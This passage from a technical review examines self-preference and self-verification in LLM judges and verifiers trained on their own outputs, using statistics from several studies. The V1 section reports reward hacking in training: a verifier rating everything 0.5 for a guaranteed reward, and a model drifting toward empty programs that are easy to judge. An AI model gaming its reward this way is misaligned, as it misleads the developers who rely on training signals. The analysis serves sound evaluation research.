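|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 |

Claude's score fell by 19.5 points on its own pairs, but GPT-4o also found those pairs slightly harder. To remove the general difficulty of each set, one can compare the two judges on the same pairs and average the results:

$$\text{own-answer effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(44.8-53.9)+(56.6-64.3)\big] = -8.4$$

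If the effect is the same size for both judges, each scored about 8 points lower on its own pairs than expected from its ability and the difficulty of the set. The sum in the brackets, −16.8 points, is about three standard errors from zero even if we treat all four scores as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The mix of subjects doesn't explain the effect either. Claude's set has a larger share of knowledge questions (57% against 44%), but reweighting GPT-4o's set to match lowers the two judges' scores there by only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

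A model's preference for its own writing can't be the cause, because the same model wrote both answers in every pair. A more likely cause is how Tan and colleagues selected the questions. Claude's pairs come entirely from questions that Claude can't answer reliably, whereas GPT-4o's pairs may include many that Claude always gets right.

A judge could score much lower on its own answers simply because it can reliably solve fewer of the questions behind them. Suppose a judge always picks the right answer when it can reliably solve the question, and does so half the time otherwise. If it could reliably solve none of the questions in its own pairs and 30% of those in the other model's pairs, it would score 50% on its own and 65% on the other model's. This 15-point gap would appear even if the judge had no bias.

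Tan and colleagues also had the models answer the questions in GPT-4o's set directly. Claude solved 64.6% of them and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. The two scores match less closely within individual subjects. For example, Claude solved 88.1% of the coding questions but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. Still, if a judge's score mostly follows its ability to solve the questions, questions selected because Claude struggles with them would lower Claude's score no matter who wrote the answers.

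A cleaner test would keep only questions that both generators answer inconsistently, and use a pair of answers from each generator for every question. Both judges would then evaluate both generators' answers to the same questions.

### Verifier gain

Testers can avoid this selection problem by having models judge single answers to a fixed set of questions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* does this on a large scale. Its main measure is verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only the answers the verifier accepts.

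Gain and accuracy can rank two verifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| True negative rate | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correct answers accepted | 760 | 600 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 78% |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 88% | 97% |
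| Verifier gain | 8 points | 17 points |

Verifier B makes more mistakes overall, but mostly by rejecting correct answers, which the generator can replace. The generator therefore has to write about 1.6 answers for each one that B accepts, compared with 1.2 for A.

The gain is meant to predict how much a system improves when it keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. The researchers tested this with 144 combinations of generator and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Combinations with a higher calculated gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

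However, the calculation pools the answers to all problems, so it can overstate the benefit. If the 800 correct answers came from problems the generator always solves, and the 200 wrong ones from problems it never solves, resampling would leave accuracy at 80% with either verifier. In that case, a verifier would help only if the system could leave problems unanswered.

### Own answers, the same family and other families

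The study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers group them into seven families, counting base models separately from versions post-trained as assistants. The nine tasks include school and competition maths, science, general knowledge, common sense and three kinds of generated problem: Sudoku, logic formulas and matrix multiplication. Each verifier reads a problem and an answer, reasons in writing and ends with "correct" or "incorrect".

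In the main comparison, the 21 post-trained models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. Gains were often larger across families than within one, and were smallest when models judged their own answers. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers in all three settings, but they also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

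Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers. The researchers suspect these models had already checked their work while solving. At least one phrase such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Generator strength could explain much of this pattern. A strong model that verifies its own answers always judges a strong generator, whose mistakes are fewer and harder to catch. When the same model verifies other families, the average includes generators as weak as Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison therefore changes both who wrote the answers and how good they are, and the averages don't separate the two effects.

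The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were. They took the three smallest post-trained models from each of four families, converted every solution into a vector with a text-embedding model, and averaged the cosine similarity of two models' solutions to the same problems. Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families it showed no clear trend.

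Strong models' solutions may resemble each other just because they are right, so this result could again reflect strength. A second similarity measure is less open to that objection because it compares different verifiers on the same generator's answers. It takes the average log-probability that a verifier assigns to each token of a generator's text, then subtracts that generator's average across all verifiers. Higher values were again associated with more accepted mistakes, within and across families, and with smaller gains across families. However, verifiers that assign high probability to most text might also be more lenient, which could explain this result.

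The researchers compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with their base versions to study the effect of reasoning training. Post-training improved problem solving by 8.2% and 35.4% on average. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification, but gain more from verifying other families' answers. The smaller gain from self-verification may only mean that fewer mistakes were left to remove, because training changed the generator as well as the verifier. The cross-family improvement is better evidence of a change in verification skill, because the answers came from largely the same models before and after training.

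Gains from verification also depended on the task and were largest for maths, Sudoku and logic formulas. A filled-in Sudoku is quick to check, but checking a matrix product takes about as much work as calculating it, and checking a fact requires knowing it. On every task, models gained little from verifying their own answers.

The study recommends choosing a verifier whose solutions differ from the generator's. An outside verifier is often also stronger, so the benefit of using a different model is hard to isolate. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, verification by GPT-5.4 reached an AUROC of 0.821, against 0.726 when models verified their own answers. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models reached 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs. Much of the advantage may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the best verifier, although every model did worst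 on its own answers.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had the same problem in a small experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that wrote the pieces plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A lightweight outside model did no better than the original model. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also can't show whether a model overlooks mistakes that it makes naturally.

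### Whether verifiers accept their own errors more often

*Verification Mirage*, the study of medical images described earlier, separates the effect of authorship from that of generator strength. Its six small open models wrote 20,394 wrong answers to questions from five datasets, and every model judged all of them, giving 122,364 judgments. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake.

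The full regression has the form given earlier, but with a separate own-error effect, $c_V$, for each verifier. It also adjusts for the dataset, the question and how each verifier handles each question. The odds ratio is $e^{c_V}$, and a value above 1 means the verifier is more likely to accept its own mistakes than another model's.

The last column turns the ratios into percentages for a case in which the verifier would accept half of comparable mistakes by other models.

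| Verifier | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Own mistakes accepted, if 50% for others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 90% |

These effects are large, and neither lenient verifiers nor convincing generators can account for them. But they don't show that a model recognises or favours its own writing. In a follow-up on 1,503 wrong answers, the researchers had the model that wrote each one answer the question again without seeing its first attempt. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A verifier that solves the question again and compares answers would therefore accept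 most of its own errors, while rejecting other models' errors whenever they differed from its new answer.

If that is how the verifiers work, they should also accept more of their own correct answers. In a test on 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the six verifiers accepted their own correct answers 10.5 points more often on average than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong ones. So most of the effect is a general shift towards accepting their own answers. The average of the true positive and true negative rates is only about 3.5 points lower when they judge their own answers.

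The extra leniency towards wrong answers was 7.1 points overall (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). It ranged from −7.1 points for Phi-4 to +26.0 for Gemma-4, and no single verifier's result stayed significant after correction for testing six verifiers.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) provides further evidence that an answer's plausibility affects how a model judges it. A model that tended to endorse its own answers also judged wrong answers that it had not produced. It then changed its answer in 75% of trials with hard-to-reject wrong answers, 93% with easy ones and 99% with unrelated ones. The researchers conclude that the tendency to say yes depends on how difficult the evaluation is. A model's own mistakes are probably among the difficult cases, since they seemed right to the model when it wrote them.

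### How much self-preference is deserved

A judge may prefer its own answer to another model's because its own is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models.

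Using only pairs with exactly one correct answer, the researchers defined two measures:

$$\text{legitimate ratio} = \frac{\text{judge prefers its own answer, and it is correct}}{\text{judge prefers its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful propensity} = \frac{\text{judge prefers its own answer, and it is wrong}}{\text{judge's own answer is wrong}}$$

Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tests. They were also more accurate judges. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

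The legitimate ratio and the harmful propensity can both be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs. If it prefers its own answer in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10, its legitimate ratio is 88/96, or 92%, and its harmful propensity is 80%. A judge that always chose its own answer would still have a legitimate ratio of 90%, so a high ratio mainly shows that the model writes good answers.

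The harmful propensity has a selection problem like JudgeBench's, because it includes only questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that can't solve a question may well pick the wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison:

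$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

Both comparisons use the same better answer as the alternative. If the judge merely finds the question difficult, $\Delta$ should be near zero. The table gives results for some of their judges, with the middle column of figures calculated by subtraction.

| Judge and test | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Δ |
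|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, maths | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

Across nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The results varied widely between judges. Some had negative values, while Qwen2.5-72B retained 31% to 40% of its apparent self-preference on the maths, knowledge and programming tests. Its maths result is based on only 20 questions because a strong model gets few maths questions wrong.

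The other model's wrong answer may be a different mistake, which the judge finds easier to reject, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. The remaining self-preference therefore can't come entirely from the judge arriving at the same wrong answer again. The wording or style of reasoning may play a part.

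The medical image study did not match wrong answers in this way, which may be one reason its effects look so much larger. Its verifiers also saw one answer at a time, whereas Roytburg and colleagues' judges always had a better answer to compare with.

The control also matters for attempts to reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and was lowest for models trained to reason at length. Using the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer, which would lower the raw figure even if the judge still favoured its own mistakes over other models' mistakes as much as before.

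### Self-preference without an answer key

For essays or medical advice, testers need another way to separate bias from the part of a score that the answer deserves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgment of the answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that adjusts for quality, and finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers while Llama models underrated theirs on faithfulness. Adjusting for length hardly changed the estimates.

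Results for newer models are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, fitted a regression to 7,489 judgments by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's answers failed, it found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a preference for their own answers in the raw ratings from ten judges, but it disappeared under closer analysis. Two judges gave inflated ratings that barely distinguished good work from bad, and other judges also rated the strongest models' work highly.

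Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked, and each then ranked all eight answers with the authors' names hidden. The measure compares two rankings of the same answer:

$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the author}$$

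On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight models showed this bias. The bias was smaller in simulated conversations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, by 0.09 positions, so the bias doesn't depend on author labels.

Comparing judges on the same answer controls for answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model that knows an unusual but important fact will include it in its answer and reward it when ranking, while less informed judges may overlook it. Such knowledge can't easily explain the whole result, since models whose answers ranked among the weakest also favoured their own. Without an answer key, we can't tell how much of the models' preference for their own answers is deserved.

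## Results for verifiers trained on their own outputs

Reinforcement learning on maths or code produces thousands of answers that a program has marked right or wrong. Ordinary training uses each answer for one update, then discards it. Several recent systems reuse these answers to train the same model as a verifier, which adds little work because the labels already exist. In this section, a verifier's own outputs are answers that the same model wrote during training, unless otherwise stated.

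Most of these papers also test the verifier on its own answers. That is the right test for a model that will only check its own answers, but it shows little about how well the verifier would judge another model's.

### How one model learns to answer and to verify

The systems differ in detail, but a training step usually goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and labels it right or wrong.
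3. A template turns some of these answers into new prompts, which ask the same model whether the answer is correct.
4. The program rewards each verdict that matches the label.
5. The optimiser updates the model on both tasks together.

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the error that joint training is meant to fix. The problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. A model trained only to answer gave 222, then accepted it after checking only that it was divisible by 2 and 3. But 222 isn't divisible by 10, and the right answer is 2220. Under joint training, the program would mark 222 as wrong, and the model would earn a reward for rejecting it.

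The combined objective adds the two tasks together:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{answer}}(\theta) + \lambda\, J_{\text{verify}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much verification counts. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The verification term takes two forms. In the simpler one, the model doesn't write a check at all, and training raises the log-probability of the right verdict:

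$$J_{\text{verify}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(c \mid x, y, I)\big]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the answer, $I$ the question about correctness and $c$ the correct reply, "Yes" or "No". A model that gives the correct reply a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one that gives it 0.3 scores −1.20. In the other form, the model writes a critique and a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict is right. Some systems have no explicit $\lambda$ and control the balance through the amount of data. Liu, Liang and colleagues used 128 verification prompts for every 1,024 problems.

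### RL-V and the cost of weighting verification too heavily

In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) used the simpler form in a method they call RL-V. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH competition problems. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong answers to verify, so the model couldn't do well by always outputting "Yes".

They then varied the weight $\lambda$. With GRPO, increasing it raised the verifier's accuracy from about 50%, which is chance on a balanced set, to about 80%, but reduced the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, which compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for the other answers to the same problem, the verifier improved just as much, and the share of problems solved peaked at around $\lambda = 1$ before declining slightly. The trade-off therefore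 depends on the algorithm, and a developer who reports only the verifier's accuracy could hide a large loss in problem solving. If each version of the model judged its own answers, some of the accuracy gain under GRPO could also be due to the generator getting weaker, because a weaker generator's mistakes are usually easier to catch.

At test time, RL-V mostly uses weighted voting, which adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Weighted voting picks 15, because its total score is 1.7 against 0.8 for 12, whereas a majority vote would pick 12.

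The baseline was the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and prompted with the same Yes/No question. With 512 solutions per problem, RL-V was 4% more accurate on MATH500, a 500-problem test set from MATH, and more than 10% more accurate on the physics questions in GPQA. It also did better on harder problems that each combine two skills from MATH. The test questions differ from the training questions, and the physics questions also come from a different domain. But joint training also improved the model's answers, so the gains come from both better answers and better selection.

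A further experiment separates the two effects. Sareen and colleagues used the trained verifier to judge answers that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced before training. The model solved 34.1% of problems in one attempt at that point, and 58.6% after training. Weighted voting beat a plain majority vote by 5%. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the verifier must account for the difference.

They describe this as generalisation because the verifier had trained on answers from the improved model. However, training began from the base model, so the earliest verification examples came from almost the same model as the test answers. Those examples counted for less, because $\lambda$ rose gradually and reached its full value only three quarters of the way through training. The result is good evidence that the verifier still works on answers from a weaker version of its generator, but it is little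 evidence about stronger generators or other model families.

### "Trust, But Verify": when rejecting everything would score as well

Liu, Liang and colleagues developed RISE, a method in which the model writes a short critique of its answer and then rates it. They used it to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems, and compared these with models trained the same way but without the verification task. All the models answered questions from five maths tests and then judged their own answers.

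The smallest model's average verification accuracy was 74.5% with RISE, against 26.8% without it. Its ability to solve problems hardly changed (24.4% against 24.0%). A gain of almost 48 points looks impressive, but these models got most of the problems wrong, and accuracy on such an unbalanced set can be misleading. The share of correct answers is enough to work out what a verifier would score if it accepted or rejected everything:

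| Model size | Without RISE | Same model, accepting everything | With RISE | Same model, rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26.8 | 24.0 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 46.6 | 41.7 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

The last column is slightly too high because answers without a clearly marked result needed a separate rating. Even so, the models without RISE did little better than a verifier that accepts every answer, and the smallest RISE model did about as well as one that rejects every answer. Much of its improvement could come from rejecting more answers without judging them more accurately. This is clearest on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, where the smallest RISE model solved 2.9% of the problems and judged its answers correctly 85.0% of the time. A verifier that rejected every answer would have scored about 97%.

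RISE taught the models some verification skill. On MATH500, the smallest model solved 54.6% of the problems and verified its solutions with 75.9% accuracy, about 21 points above the score from accepting every solution. The 7B model also beat both simple strategies on average. Liu and colleagues would need to report the true positive and true negative rates to show how much the models learned.

The practical gains were much smaller than the rise in accuracy. When the 3B model used its own verdicts to weight a vote over four answers, it did 0.2% better than a plain majority vote. For the 7B model, the gain was 1.9%.

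Liu and colleagues also compared RISE with two outside verifiers, GPT-4o and the discriminative maths verifier Math-Shepherd-7B. The RISE models were more accurate on average. However, every answer in this comparison came from a RISE model, so RISE was judging answers from the generator it had trained on, which was unfamiliar to the outside verifiers. Liu and colleagues did not test RISE on GPT-4o's answers.

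Another of their experiments is more informative about transfer. They replaced the model's current answers with a fixed set from the final version of the model trained without RISE, and kept the amount of verification data the same. The resulting models solved problems about as well but were significantly less accurate at judging their own answers. Both sets of answers came from the same base model, so even a small difference in the source seems to matter. But the fully trained model that wrote the fixed set would have made fewer mistakes than a model early in training. A verifier that sees fewer wrong answers may learn to reject less often, and that alone would lower its accuracy on these tests.

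### V1 and the collapse into empty answers

Joint training also creates a new way to cheat, because the model writes the answers that it will later be rewarded for judging. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them in pairs. The model rates both programs in a pair from 1 to 10, and the ratings are rescaled to values between 0 and 1. The reward is

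$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\big[|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the rescaled rating and $y_i$ is 1 if program $i$ passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. If the model rates a correct program 0.9 and a faulty one 0.1, its reward is 0.9. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the rating is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise, so a rating of 0.7 for a correct program earns nothing.

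Without this cut-off, the verifier learned to rate everything 0.5. That rating always gets a reward of 0.5, which is also the average reward for guessing 0 or 1 at random, so a model that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones gains nothing by choosing 0 or 1. With the cut-off, a rating of 0.5 gets no reward, while guessing still gets 0.5 on average.

The second failure came from pairs in which both programs were wrong. An empty program is obviously wrong, so the verifier can rate two of them 0 and get the full reward. The generator gets no reward for empty programs, but both rewards update the same weights, so the model can drift towards useless answers that are easy to judge. Singh, Li and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

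A jointly trained verifier can become more accurate on its own answers because those answers have become easier to judge. Testers can rule this out by saving a fixed set of answers before training and having every version of the verifier judge them.

The training problems came from DeepCoder, a collection of about 24,000 coding tasks. At test time, the model wrote 16 programs for each new problem and compared them in pairs in a tournament. The tournament gives more weight to clear wins, so a rating of 9 against 3 can count six times as much as 7 against 6. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 279 programming problems, the tournament selected a correct program 53.9% of the time. A version trained to rate programs one at a time reached 47.4%. The pairwise version led by 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 on CodeContests.

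It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from better verification. When a model trained only to write programs used the same tournament, it trailed the model also trained to verify by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench v5. But it already trailed by 2.9 points when each model wrote a single program, with no selection. Better judging could therefore explain only about 0.7 points, or two problems. On this benchmark, at least, learning to verify seems mainly to have improved the programs the model writes.

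Singh and colleagues also trained a version on verification examples made from the base model's programs, which were collected before training. The version trained on its own current programs did better on all three benchmarks. This agrees with the RISE experiment, but each version selected from its own programs, so the higher scores could have come from a better verifier, a better generator or both. All the tests of V1's training method used new questions but the model's own programs, so they don't show whether the verifier can compare programs from another model.

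### SPARK: from a model's own maths answers to RewardBench 2

Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, went further and tested their models on public judge benchmarks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers to maths problems and reused those answers to train it on three more tasks: deciding whether an answer is correct, choosing the better of two, and correcting a wrong one. They then tested it on RewardBench 2, which contains answers from many other models and mostly covers subjects other than maths.

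| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2 | Math domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| Trained only to answer | 48.4 | 40.4 |
| Trained only to judge | 43.6 | 40.4 |
| Trained to do both | 48.3 | 43.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 55.7 |

SPARK's gain of 9.3 points is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of the average is about 1.4 points for scores near 50%. The gain also extends beyond maths. If the overall score is the usual average of six domains, Math accounts for about 2.5 of the 9.3 points, and the other five domains improved by an average of about 8 points. Among the jointly trained systems in this section, this is the best evidence that practice on a model's own answers can make it better at judging other models' answers.

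The other rows make the result harder to explain. Training on judgments alone lowered the score by 5.9 points, and training on both tasks lowered it slightly. Unlike the version trained on both tasks, SPARK keeps generating new judging examples as the model changes and adds the correction task. One or both of these differences must explain the improvement, unless the results vary a lot between training runs.

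The same method gave less consistent results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images. Its RewardBench 2 score rose from 45.8 to 49.3, with almost no change in Math (38.8 to 39.2). Its score on VL-RewardBench, a judge benchmark with images, rose from 47.7 to 62.7, and its score in that benchmark's maths section rose from 35.5 to 65.1. But a version trained only to answer questions, not to judge answers, reached 62.1 in the maths section, which is 26.6 of the 29.6 points gained. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model gained 3.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.2 on VL-RewardBench.

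Like RewardBench, these benchmarks change several things at once, so the scores can't show how much accuracy SPARK lost because the answers came from unfamiliar generators. A tester could measure that by having SPARK judge its own answers and another model's answers to the same maths problems.

### Learning from self-written judgments

*Generative Reward Models*, by Mahan and colleagues, also uses self-training, but the judge learns from its own reasoning. The paper trains Llama 3.1 8B on judgments it wrote itself, using the known preferences in UltraFeedback to identify which verdicts were right. The answers it judged came from a range of other models, so the judge never depended on one generator's style.

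The paper also tests its judges on RewardBench, which has different questions and answers written by different models. Reasoning and pooled samples had already raised the untrained Llama's score there, so only improvement beyond that level shows that training on self-written judgments added something a better prompt would not.

### Tests on a different model's answers

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test with a known outside generator. It trains language models, including Meta's open coding model CWM, to predict what a program will print for a given input. These predictions can serve as a verifier because programming problems usually come with a few public tests whose correct outputs are known. The model predicts each candidate program's output on these tests, and the system picks the candidate whose predicted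 outputs match the most correct ones.

In one example, the task is to decide whether typing one string, with some keystrokes replaced by Backspace, can produce another. The first program did not account for Backspace having no effect on an empty line. The model predicted that the program would print NO for every test case, but the expected output included two YESes, and this mismatch exposed the bug.

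The training data came from correct solutions that CWM and Qwen2.5-7B wrote for about 12,200 competition problems, which gave around 143,000 combinations of program, input and output. The jointly trained CWM correctly predicted 80.2% of the outputs of its own programs on one test set and 86.5% on the other. A version trained only to predict outputs did better, at 85.0% and 88.6%, which suggests that learning both tasks makes the model less accurate at predicting outputs. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-7B on the first test set, where joint training gave 68.4% and separate training 74.6%.

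Maimon and colleagues then used CWM to predict the outputs of programs written by Qwen3-32B. It was right 86.1% of the time, about as often as for programs it had written itself. Choosing among Qwen3-32B's programs by their predicted outputs worked almost as well as choosing by running them, and the results were similar for Qwen3-4B.

The generator was partly familiar to the model. The training data included programs by an older Qwen model, and Qwen3-32B itself had written the plain-language explanations of program runs used earlier in training. But the reward-based training used only correct programs, while the test included faulty ones, so the model also handled a change that could have lowered its performance.

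This kind of verifier should transfer to other generators' programs, because what a program prints doesn't depend on who wrote it. A model that learned to simulate programs step by step has less need for clues about a particular generator's habits. The result is limited, however, because the method needs tests with known outputs. A verifier for essays, or for maths problems without a reference answer, has nothing comparable to simulate.

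*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also tested a change of generator, using a separate verifier built from Qwen3-4B. The verifier checks a solution over several turns, once from the premises to the conclusion and once in reverse, and it can run Python. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the training answers, so the verifier's own outputs are of the second kind. The same model wrote the answers for the main tests. When choosing the best of 128 answers to each MATH500 problem, the verifier reached 79.0%, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B without the method. Without Python, the verifier reached 77.4%.

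The researchers switched to answers from Qwen3-8B for programming and for questions that require combining several facts. Judging accuracy rose from 57.14% to 70.86% on LiveCodeBench and from 40.00% to 66.00% on 150 questions from HotpotQA. The gains are large, but the generator, the domain and the verifier's tools all changed together. The verifier could search the web for HotpotQA, which may explain much of its advantage over models that judge from the text alone. It would be useful to run the untrained Qwen3-4B with the same multi-step procedure and tools as a control.

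### FARE and training on many generators

The main alternative is to train on many models' answers from the start. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million examples to train two judges called FARE. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets. For much of the rest, 12 generators from six model families produced up to 20 answers to each question, and the researchers checked these against known solutions. The examples cover maths, code, tool use and other reasoning. They include five judging tasks, among them pairwise comparison, pointwise verification and finding the wrong step in a solution.

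FARE still learns from its own judgments. For each example, the current model writes four judgments, and the researchers randomly keep one of the correct ones. If all four are wrong, they drop the example. They fine-tune the model on the judgments they kept, then move on to new examples. FARE combines self-written judgments with answers from other models, as *Generative Reward Models* did on a smaller scale.

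Comparing each FARE model with the ordinary version of the model behind it gives mixed results:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (consistent accuracy) | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 64.8 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | 79.9 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call (consistent accuracy) | 64.8 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |

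The largest gains are on When2Call, which tests judgments about tool use. Xu and colleagues had added training examples for this skill by inserting errors, such as an extra argument, into correct tool calls. These gains therefore come at least partly from covering the right domain, and don't show the value of having many generators.

The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations is a better test of that, because four different models wrote its answers. FARE-20B gained 2.7 points there, about three standard errors, while FARE-8B scored a point lower than Qwen3-8B. FARE-8B looks better against a "cold start" version of Qwen3-8B that Xu and colleagues also list, which scored 60.5 on the same test. Training on 2.5 million varied examples can evidently improve a judge, but it doesn't guarantee a gain on every set of unfamiliar answers. FARE may also have been trained on answers from the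 four test models, since existing preference datasets contain answers from many popular models. How FARE compares with much larger judges depends on how fair the baselines are.

RL Tango trains a generator and a separate verifier together, so its verifier learns from the answers of a single, changing generator. ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in maths solutions by various models, allows a rough comparison with FARE-8B. Xu and colleagues report 43.9 for the 7-billion-parameter RL Tango and 63.5 for FARE-8B. But FARE had far more training data and was trained to find wrong steps. StepWiser-7B, another specialised verifier, scored 61.9, so the number of generators may not explain the gap between RL Tango and FARE.

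None of these experiments varies only the number of generators while holding the base model and the amount of data fixed. A straightforward comparison would be to train one verifier on 100,000 answers from a single model and another on 100,000 answers to the same questions from 12 models, then test both on a model family absent from both training sets. Singh, Xu and colleagues' earlier comparison of weak and strong generators suggests that the difference might be only a few points, though it didn't include a new family either.

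### Which transfer each paper tested

| Work | Who wrote the training answers | Who wrote the test answers | Transfer tested | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sareen and colleagues (RL-V) | The model itself | The model itself, and its untrained version | Harder questions, physics, a weaker version of the generator | Stronger generators and other families |
| Liu and colleagues (RISE) | The model itself | The model itself | New maths questions | Any other generator, any other domain |
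| Singh and colleagues (V1) | The model itself | The model itself | New programming problems | Any other generator; domains other than code |
| Liu and colleagues (SPARK) | The model itself, maths only | Many other models | Generator, questions and domain together | The effect of the generator alone |
| *Generative Reward Models* | A range of models | Other models and people | Generator and questions together | The effect of the generator alone |
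| RL Tango, as tested by Xu and colleagues | Its partner generator | Various models | Finding wrong steps in other models' solutions | The effect of the generator alone |
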